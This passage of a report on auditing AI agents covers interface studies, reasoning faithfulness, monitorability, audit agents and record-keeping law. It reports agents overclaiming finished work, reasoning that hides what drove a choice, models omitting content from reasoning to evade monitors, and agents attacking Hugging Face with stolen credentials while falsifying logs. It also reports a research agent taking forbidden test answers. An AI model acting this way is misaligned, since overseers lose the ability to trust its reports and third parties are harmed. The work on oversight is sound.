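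Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three answers with each design. Two of the three answers were wrong. The full trace was always available as well.

| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

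The flowchart probably did worst because it drew attention to the agent's overall approach, which was often sensible even when the agent carried out a step badly. A box labelled "Check the reviews" looks the same whether the agent read all the reviews or only the first. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process seemed reasonable or logical. Some accepted a wrong answer simply because the display included evidence for it.

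Looking at the process did help when a whole step was missing. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required. The specification made this kind of check easier by listing the requirements the answer had to meet.

However, the comparison is weak. Each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder, and the best and worst designs differed by only six judgments out of 23. People using the specification also spent longer and opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design. This extra checking might explain their better results.

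### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the final study, the researchers attached the specification to the full trace. Selecting a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

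The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results spread:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n-2)-1}\right) \times \frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{standard}}}{s}$$

This is the version for two separate groups of results. $M_{\text{new}}$ and $M_{\text{standard}}$ are the averages for the two interfaces, $s$ is their combined standard deviation and $n$ is the total number of results. The first factor corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer averaged 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, and the correction reduces this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one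 and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when finding an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected none of the right answers with the new interface, compared with two with the standard trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. With the new interface, people therefore found the same number of errors faster, but felt surer of themselves when they missed one.

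The 95% intervals show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, the interval includes a moderate harm and a large benefit. For time saved, it includes zero. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats judgments by the same person as if they came from different people.

A study of 12 people is more useful for finding problems than for measuring them. If a flaw affects one user in five, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will run into it. A single case was enough to show that someone could believe a false log. But even if every judgment were independent, catching 13 of 24 errors would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Detecting a slight difference between two interfaces would require much larger groups.

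The green ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. They did not test the interface without ticks. Participants could use an ordinary browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. Several said they would not go to that effort in everyday use.

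### Errors that the trace leaves out

Changing the length of a trace isn't enough to make errors easy to find, because a full trace hides them among other details and a summary can omit them. Readers need to see the details the answer depends on. In the final study, people often checked parts that were clearly right or wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. With the aquarium passes, the saving would still be wrong if the arithmetic was correct but the youth price was a wrong guess.

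A trace also describes what the agent did, so it is hard to notice a source the agent never opened. Every participant in the final study thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. In the second study, other participants had asked to see alternative routes to an answer, which Agentic Path Maps show.

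People can struggle to answer even direct questions about a run. *AgentStepper* (2026) gave 12 computer science students and PhD candidates 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a coding agent that got stuck repeating the same edit. The median score was 64% for the six who used the agent's ordinary logs and 67% for the six who used an interactive debugger. Scores varied widely within both groups, and people who knew more about agents generally did better. The study is too small to rule out a useful benefit from the debugger, but it shows that a complete log doesn't guarantee that readers understand the run.

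### Long reasoning traces

Many AI products also show the model's reasoning, the text it generates while working towards an answer, and companies often present this as transparency. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) used a preregistered experiment with 559 participants to test whether seeing the reasoning helps people. Each participant solved ten logic problems like those in the US law school admission test, with help from a chatbot. The chatbot showed its answer alone, a full reasoning trace before the answer, or a summary of its reasoning alongside the answer.

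| What participants saw | Problems solved, out of 10 | Participants' own estimate | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

People with the full trace scored significantly lower than those who saw only the answer, although the researchers had predicted that both kinds of trace would raise scores. They thought they had done just as well and rated their workload no higher, so they apparently did not notice that the trace had hindered them. Both kinds of trace increased trust.

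Participants' comments suggest why. In the full-trace group, 35% described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, while only 21% formed their own answer and compared it with the model's reasoning. The models answered half of these problems correctly, so a participant who followed them without checking would score 5, not far below the full-trace group's score.

The experiment can't show that trace length caused the lower scores. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, while the other two groups saw output from GPT-5. Both models scored 5 out of 10, but one model's mistakes may have been more convincing than the other's. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner because both came from GPT-5. It shows that a summary can make people trust a system more without helping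 them perform better.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated the long traces of the model R1 as harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries of them. These ratings support the case for shorter traces, but they don't show whether readers of the summaries would find more errors.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a factual claim, with two passages of evidence one click away. People who saw an explanation were no more likely to over-rely on the model than people who did not. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. In the experiment with the fictitious model Theta, by contrast, explanations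 increased acceptance of wrong answers, and most people never opened a source. Having the relevant passages close at hand may explain the difference, though the tasks also differed.

### Finding errors in short explanations

Larger studies show that layout can help people find errors when the faulty step is on the screen. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to find any wrong step in solutions to school maths problems. Each person saw the solutions in one of four formats.

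| Format | Errors detected | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | About 60 seconds |
| Steps written like program code | 82.5% | About 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph succeeded where Magentic-UI's flowchart had struggled, probably because it showed the values and operations, so readers could redo the calculation. They can't check a box representing a web search in the same way. The shape of the graph explains only part of the benefit, since all three interactive formats also used matching colours and listed the facts of the problem beside the solution. The researchers drew solutions from a pool with nine faulty ones for every correct one, so the results are weak evidence of how often readers mistake correct solutions for faulty ones.

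More structure can also make checking harder. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people examine answers in six formats. Some answers contained a single planted error. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, people located the error 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct explanations. When the explanation began with a plan and then carried it out, they located the error 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet the planned format got the most votes for overall favourite, 26% compared with 22% for the ordinary steps.

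Each participant judged each format only once in the error-finding test, so these percentages rest on few judgments. The explanations were also short, averaging about four steps. Plain text may work well at that length but become unmanageable when an agent has taken hundreds of actions.

### Choosing what to build

Linking an answer's requirements to the relevant part of the trace is promising, but so far the evidence shows only that it saves time. Highlighting values and letting people move through the steps helped them find errors in maths, but nobody has shown the same gain for long agent runs. Replacing the full reasoning with a summary may avoid some harm, but designers shouldn't expect it to improve people's judgment.

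The evidence for lists of assumptions is mainly that users like them. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies praised the lists, and two used them to find errors, but no study tested the lists separately from the rest of the interface. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, whereas a product would need software to identify the assumptions. Users might take a short list to mean that there was little to worry about. Participants also liked annotated screenshots and asked for colour coding and a way to question the agent about its trace, but none of these features has been tested on its own.

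Preferences are an unreliable guide to which designs help people find errors, even when people rank the designs specifically for checking. In the second Magentic-UI study, participants ranked the original trace last overall, but the eight who also ranked the designs for checking put it first for that purpose because it contained the most detail. In the first study, people using the same kind of trace missed important errors. Pista's users felt more ownership of their spreadsheets, but the spreadsheets were not clearly better.

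Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the model's. This could help people compare the two instead of following along, but the experiment did not test it properly. The full-trace version had a button meant to encourage people to form an answer first, and the people who used that version did worst. However, that version also had a different model and a long trace, which could have outweighed any benefit from the button.

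A safer change is to stop presenting the agent's own report as confirmation. An interface could reserve green ticks for requirements it has checked against another source, and mark the rest as unverified. For the pizza order, it could read the cart directly and show the two items there beside the three in the agent's log.

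## Records written or read by AI models

The false pizza log shows that a record can mislead even a careful reader when the agent supplies its contents. For long runs, another model often summarizes the record before anyone reads it. Three kinds of statement can therefore be false, and each needs a different check.

| Statement | Example from the aquarium | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report of an action | "I bought 56 tickets." | Look up the order in the aquarium's own records |
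| The agent's stated reason | "I chose the resident fare because the school is in the state." | Change the school's address, repeat the run many times and see whether the choice changes |
| Another model's summary of the run | "The purchase went smoothly." | Compare it with the full log and look for anything it left out |

Reports of actions are the easiest to check because outside systems often record them too. Testing a stated reason requires an experiment. For example, if an agent says it chose the resident fare because the school was in the same state, but still picks that fare for a school in another state, its stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The experiment needs the same model and web pages, and it shows what the agent tends to do, not what determined the original choice.

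To find what a summary leaves out, a reader has to read the log that the summary was meant to save them from reading.

### Reports of work the agent did not do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents misreport their work on tasks that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent wrote a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Runs with false claims were more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent opened every file. These rates may not hold for everyday work.

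The errors mostly make the agent's work look better than it was. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the agents had received. The record contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that reported partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that auditors should spend most of their time on claims of success. In one case, the model Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as validated, with every citation working, although it had received feedback from the test's automated judge one round earlier that none of the citations matched.

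Other false reports are harder to spot because they contain some truth. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false claims by type and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In the largest group, with 110 claims, agents presented unfinished work as complete. In another 71, they promised that the program would handle a situation it didn't, and in 56 they treated a partial check as proof that all of the work was correct. One agent reported that all its tasks were complete after two tests passed, but its code stopped early for some kinds of database key and never created the required indexes. The study sorted claims already known to be false, so these figures don't show how common false reports are.

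A log would show that this agent had edited the code and passed the tests, but not whether the tests covered what the user needed. Someone has to try a program to check a claim that it works.

### Reasons that may not be faithful

A model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, may not faithfully show why the model made a choice, even though it looks like direct evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* points out that a chain of thought doesn't represent everything the model computes.

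Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models give faithful accounts of their reasoning. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, though both models are now old.

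*Lie to Me* (2026) found the same problem across several families of models, though to very different degrees. Models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. They also often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but not in their answer. A product that displays only the answer would hide that acknowledgment from the user.

Products differ in how much reasoning they show. Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek R1 can display the full text. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary written by a model instead. Such a summary may misstate the reasoning, and the reasoning itself may not reflect what determined the model's choice. The interface should at least label the summary as one.

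A model may also write down less of what it works out. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different set of tasks and estimated that the figure was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were so easy for Astra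 that the true value could be between 8 minutes and an hour.

A human reader therefore can't infer from short reasoning that the model had little to work out. A person can choose a ticket fare in a few seconds, so a model could easily choose one without writing anything about residence.

AISI also found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's description of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their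 reasoning as they grow more capable.

An agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that checking reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone. AISI also considers this monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning to carry out. But the reasoning is better evidence of misbehaviour than of its absence. If an agent writes that it will skip a file, an auditor has good reason to investigate. If it doesn't mention skipping files, the auditor still has to check the log to see whether it opened them all.

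### Why people use models to read the record

People often can't read everything that agents write. Suppose a token averages three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute. A run that produces 20,000 tokens then contains 15,000 words and takes an hour to read. Someone who delegates ten such tasks a day would need ten hours to read the records, even without stopping to check anything.

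Some runs are far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI research skills in which agents generated almost 13 million tokens. At the same speed, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read them. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning.

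### An investigation of 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

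The records included more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading all the transcripts would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Three people reading eight hours a day would finish about three transcripts in six days.

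The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysis agents, which often managed other agents, searched for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could fully check.

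METR caught several mistakes made by its analysis agents, some only after a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that no team could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

More worryingly, the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested the first account might have *overstated* the concern, partly because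 other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had what amounted to a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any.

The investigators had better evidence where they could check the data against another source. To find out how much of the board's activity their transcripts covered, they picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsified entries they found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none,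 but acknowledged that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no sign in a transcript.

The public has to rely on summaries even more than the investigators did. OpenAI allowed METR to publish at most thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, and METR paraphrased others.

### DiscoveryAgent's audit agents

METR's analysis agents had to work with whatever records the incident had left. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) designed the record together with the AI agents that read it. DiscoveryAgent is a system for long scientific projects. Its agents test a hypothesis and report back, and a scientist then chooses the next hypothesis. The system saves every query, result and version of the code so that people can return to an earlier state of the project.

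Audit agents, which take no part in the research, can read all these files. A scientist can ask an audit agent why an analysis took a certain form, where the analysis is in the code, or whether a result can be reproduced.

The researchers tested the audit agents by corrupting claims. They took 50 claims from the system's final report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. The auditor had to find the altered claims and give evidence against each from the stored record. The researchers scored it with F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms:

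$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{errors found}}{2 \times \text{errors found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{errors missed}}$$

As the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol scored an average of 0.965 when it had the record and 0.268 when it had the report but not the record. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly rejected one good claim would score 0.96. Rejecting all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record GPT-5.6 Sol must have missed most of the altered claims.

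The organization of the record also mattered. Auditors did worse on the same test when they used the records of two other research systems. One altered claim raised a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted pointed to another file for the true figure. In another case, the altered report left out a warning about how the agent had evaluated its model. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

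This test favored the audit agents because the researchers had built the system being tested and created only errors that contradicted the record. An audit agent might do much worse at spotting a bad scientific assumption that appears in both the report and the record. GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that made mistakes for METR, when nobody had organized the evidence in advance or knew which errors to look for.

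Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find errors inserted into a research paper written from another project's record. All eight received the paper and the code, and four also received the stored record and an audit agent.

| Result | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
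| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but its true size is very uncertain because each group had only four people. One group had both the audit agent and the record and the other had neither, so the study can't show how much each helped. More than half of the problems reported with the audit agent's help matched no inserted error. Some may have been real faults in the paper, and others false alarms. In one case, the audit agent withdrew an objection after a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

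The audit agents also helped uncover a real breach. In a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, an audit agent traced suspicious data to a download of the answers reserved for the final test, which the research agent had been told to avoid. The researchers restored the state saved before the download, tightened the restrictions and reran the later work.

### Checking the auditor

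One objection to audit agents is that people who couldn't trust the first agent's report now have to trust another model's report about it. That model may make the same mistakes or favor the agent it is auditing. Choosing an auditor from a different company may help, but models from different companies sometimes share errors, as Ding found with multiple-choice questions.

The usual reply is that people don't have to trust the auditor, because they can check a random sample of its claims if each one links to a place in the record. *Transect*, for instance, puts model-written labels on a timeline of the run and lets reviewers trace each label back to the steps it describes. If a person checks 30 random claims from an audit containing thousands and all 30 are right, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the claims are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks.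 At five minutes each, 30 checks take two and a half hours and 300 take 25 hours, which is far less time than reading the transcripts would take.

This is a good way to check for false claims, but a sample of what the auditor wrote can't reveal what it left out. To find omissions, the person has to start from the record and check whether the audit mentions the important events. Random sampling works badly when those events are rare. If one run in a thousand contains a serious breach, a sample of 30 runs has only a 3% chance of including one. Ordinary software can use outside records to list every action of certain kinds, such as payments and deletions, so nobody has to rely on a model to notice them. Planting errors, as Queen and colleagues did, gives an estimate of how many other errors the auditor misses, but only for the kinds that were planted.

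Tracing a claim to its source also takes judgment. An account of the malicious change at Hugging Face could describe a real event accurately and still make it seem routine. A person who confirmed only that the event was in the transcript would accept the claim as correct. The person checking has to read enough of the surrounding transcript to see what the agent was trying to do.

Pilditch and colleagues also warn that people using a model to analyze transcripts have a lot of freedom in how they do it. Someone who rewords the instructions several times may eventually get the conclusion they expected. *Transect* therefore keeps the task description and the list of behaviours to look for in a reusable file. If an audit saves this file with the auditing model's name and settings, another person can repeat the analysis, or run it with a different model and see where the results disagree.

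## Whether a readable record should be required

Nobody can audit a run unless someone kept a record of it. Companies have reasons to keep one, such as finding faults, and reasons not to, since a customer or a regulator could use it against them. The case for making them keep one has five steps:

1. Some person or organization must answer for what an agent does.
2. Testing an agent beforehand can't show what it did in a particular run.
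3. Running the task again may not reproduce what happened, so the record is the main evidence.
4. The people who must answer for the run need to understand that evidence.
5. Companies should therefore keep a record that those people can read.

The argument is convincing for payments, deletions and decisions about people. It is weaker for the thousands of minor steps in between, and it doesn't show that anyone will use the record.

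### Responsibility without records

Saarinen's company keeps a person responsible for every delegated task because an agent can't pay damages or lose its job. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority likewise holds in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the organizations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable.

A court can hold a company responsible without knowing what happened inside its software. A tribunal ruled against Air Canada even though the airline provided no information about its chatbot. If companies had to pay for any harm their agents caused, whatever the reason, they would have a motive to keep useful records, and the law might not need to require them.

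Even then, someone has to prove that the harm happened and that the agent caused it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, but a person whose agent worked unattended has none, and the only log may belong to the company they want to sue.

Liability rules also determine who pays for harm, but they don't explain what caused it. Suppose the company behind the food-ordering agent had to compensate every customer who had an allergic reaction. Without a record, nobody would know whether the model had dropped the allergy from the order, so the next customer would face the same risk. A record can also protect employees who clicked "Allow" by showing what the approval prompt left out.

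### Tests, reruns and replays

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give two reasons why testing can't catch every problem in advance. Developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list everything an agent might do. Thorough testing of long tasks also costs more than most organizations using agents can afford.

Even a perfect test would show only how often an agent makes mistakes. If an agent charges the wrong fare once in 100 purchases, a company that sells 10,000 tickets can expect about 100 mistakes, but it can't learn from the test which customers to refund. For cheap purchases, the company could refund anyone who complains. That wouldn't work for a deleted archive or a rejected job application, where the person needs to know about their own case and may not realize there is anything to complain about.

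Rerunning an agent shows only what it tends to do. If it repeats a mistake in 19 of 20 reruns, it is clearly prone to that mistake. But reruns without the mistake prove little. An agent that makes a mistake in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 20 reruns without making it, so a company could honestly report that it could not reproduce a real problem.

A company can sometimes reproduce an output word for word if it saved the model, the random seed, the full prompt and every tool result, and used batch-invariant arithmetic. This is an exception to the third premise, but it hardly weakens the case for records, because the saved materials are themselves a record, and a much larger one than a list of actions.

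A replay can't show what happened outside the model. It might reproduce the agent's instruction to pay $1,080, but only the payment service or the bank can show whether the card was charged twice. The "record" in the third premise therefore has to include other organizations' records.

### Who needs to understand the evidence

If a model can read the log, perhaps people don't need to. Audit agents have already helped people find planted errors. A company could store its logs in whatever form suits software and let a model answer questions about them in plain language.

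This objection holds for most of a log, since no manager needs to read 10,000 page loads. It fails when somebody disputes the model's answer. A customer contesting a charge, or a judge deciding between two accounts, must be able to trace a claim to the entry behind it and understand that entry without relying on another model. The fourth premise is therefore too broad. People need to be able to reach and understand the entries that support a finding, but the rest can stay in a technical format.

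### Keeping a log and making it readable

To meet a duty to keep a log, a company must record events as they happen, because nobody can recreate them later, but it can often meet a duty to make the log readable afterward. Software could turn "child_res=50" into "50 children at the resident fare" a year after the purchase. But it couldn't recover what the teacher saw if the log never stored the approval prompt.

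A law could therefore specify what a log must contain and, in many cases, require a readable version only on request. But readers who can still do something about the result should get a readable version without having to ask. The aquarium teacher, for example, needs a receipt before the class trip, while there may be time to correct the tickets.

The two duties also differ in cost. Storing a log usually costs little, though it carries a privacy risk. Making records readable takes design work and tests with real readers, and a company has to repeat some of that work when its product changes. Reading every record would cost far more, so a duty to make records readable can't sensibly include a duty to read them all. If a shop's agents made a million purchases a month and a person spent 30 seconds on each receipt, the reading would take more than 8,000 hours a month, the work of about 50 full-time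 employees.

The following division would put the effort where a mistake does most harm.

| What the agent does | What the company should keep | Who should be able to read it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and reads public web pages | A brief log, deleted early | A technician, if a fault occurs |
| Pays, sends a message or deletes something | The request, the approval as displayed and the effect | The user, immediately |
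| Helps decide about a person, such as a job applicant | The information used, the rule applied and any human changes | The employer's reviewer before the decision, and the applicant on request |
| Gets around a restriction or enters a system without permission | The full log, protected against alteration | A trained investigator, as soon as possible |

A company can't always tell at the start which row a run will fall into. For example, an agent reading public pages might find a password and use it. The company therefore has to keep the brief log long enough for someone to notice such a change, and the software should preserve the rest of the run after certain events, such as a refused login.

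### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies systems by use. Its logging rules cover only "high-risk" uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit as examples. The rules would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that buys aquarium tickets.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after its release, and letting the organization that uses it oversee its operation. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched,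 what input produced a match and who verified the result. The article doesn't specify whether a person must be able to read the log.

The neighbouring articles mention readability, but they apply it to things other than the logs. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to come with instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". Where relevant, these instructions must describe the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs. A log full of entries like "child_res=50" could probably comply if the manual explained them. Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, but an agent's run contains more than its output.

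The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to a rule about the interface. Providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 doesn't specifically require a readable trace, though one would be an obvious way to meet some of these requirements. It also concerns oversight while the system is in use rather than an audit months later.

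These duties mostly protect people at work. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so a family with a shopping agent is not a deployer. A rejected job applicant isn't one either. However, the employer must tell applicants that a high-risk system helped to decide about them, and a separate article gives some applicants a right to an explanation.

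The Act also requires providers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose. Six months will often be too short for a dispute. By the time the tribunal ruled on Moffatt's claim, more than a year after the chatbot's reply, a log kept for only six months would have been gone, unless the complaint had led the airline to save it.

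Some lawyers and researchers think companies will need to record more than Article 12 seems to require. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures arise from how they divide the work, oversee it and repair mistakes. For example, a log might show that an agent rejected an applicant at 10:04 but not that two recruiters each thought the other was checking. This is an interpretation of the law, since Article 12 does not mention how people and AI divide work, oversee it or repair mistakes.

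IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes a similar point about Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove anyone is overseeing the system. Better evidence would name the reviewer and show what they may decide, when they should step in, whom they would alert and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

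### The delay to December 2027

None of these logging and oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly.

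Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the EU should have fixed them instead of postponing them. The extra time could help with record-keeping if the standards specify what an agent's log should contain. Otherwise, companies will face the same open-ended article sixteen months later.

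The amendment also clarifies an exemption for older systems. A company that has lawfully put one unit of a system into use before the deadline can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. Providers often replace the language model behind an agent, so how far the exemption covers agents will depend largely on whether regulators count that as a significant change.

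### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's framework is guidance for organizations that use agents. IMDA published it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May with new practices and case studies, including some on automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

The January version deals with agents more directly than the EU's articles do. It recommends giving every agent its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. People shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Organizations should also record whether the agent is acting independently or on someone's behalf, and who gave it authority. These records would help an auditor establish who authorized an action.

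IMDA also separates the record from the request a person sees when approving an action. It advises organizations to keep these requests short and clear rather than show people long logs or raw data. It recommends requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also says software should monitor the logged events and raise an alert when, for example, an agent repeatedly fails to call a tool. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, and it tells organizations to audit whether their human oversight still works.

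The main general framework in the United States is also voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, recommends that organizations define, assess and document how people will oversee an AI system, but it does not prescribe a particular log of an agent's actions.

### Regulating the interface directly

A law could also set requirements for what appears on the screen. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, point out that governments already do this in other areas. Several countries require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button, and accessibility laws require software to work for people with visual and motor impairments.

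Rules that require visible features are appealing because developers must also build the capabilities that make those features work. For example, a developer can't offer a working "Stop" button without building an agent that stops. Feng and colleagues examined 22 publicly available agent systems and grouped the features they found into six design patterns that a regulator could require.

| Pattern | What the user gets | Main difficulty |
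|---|---|---|
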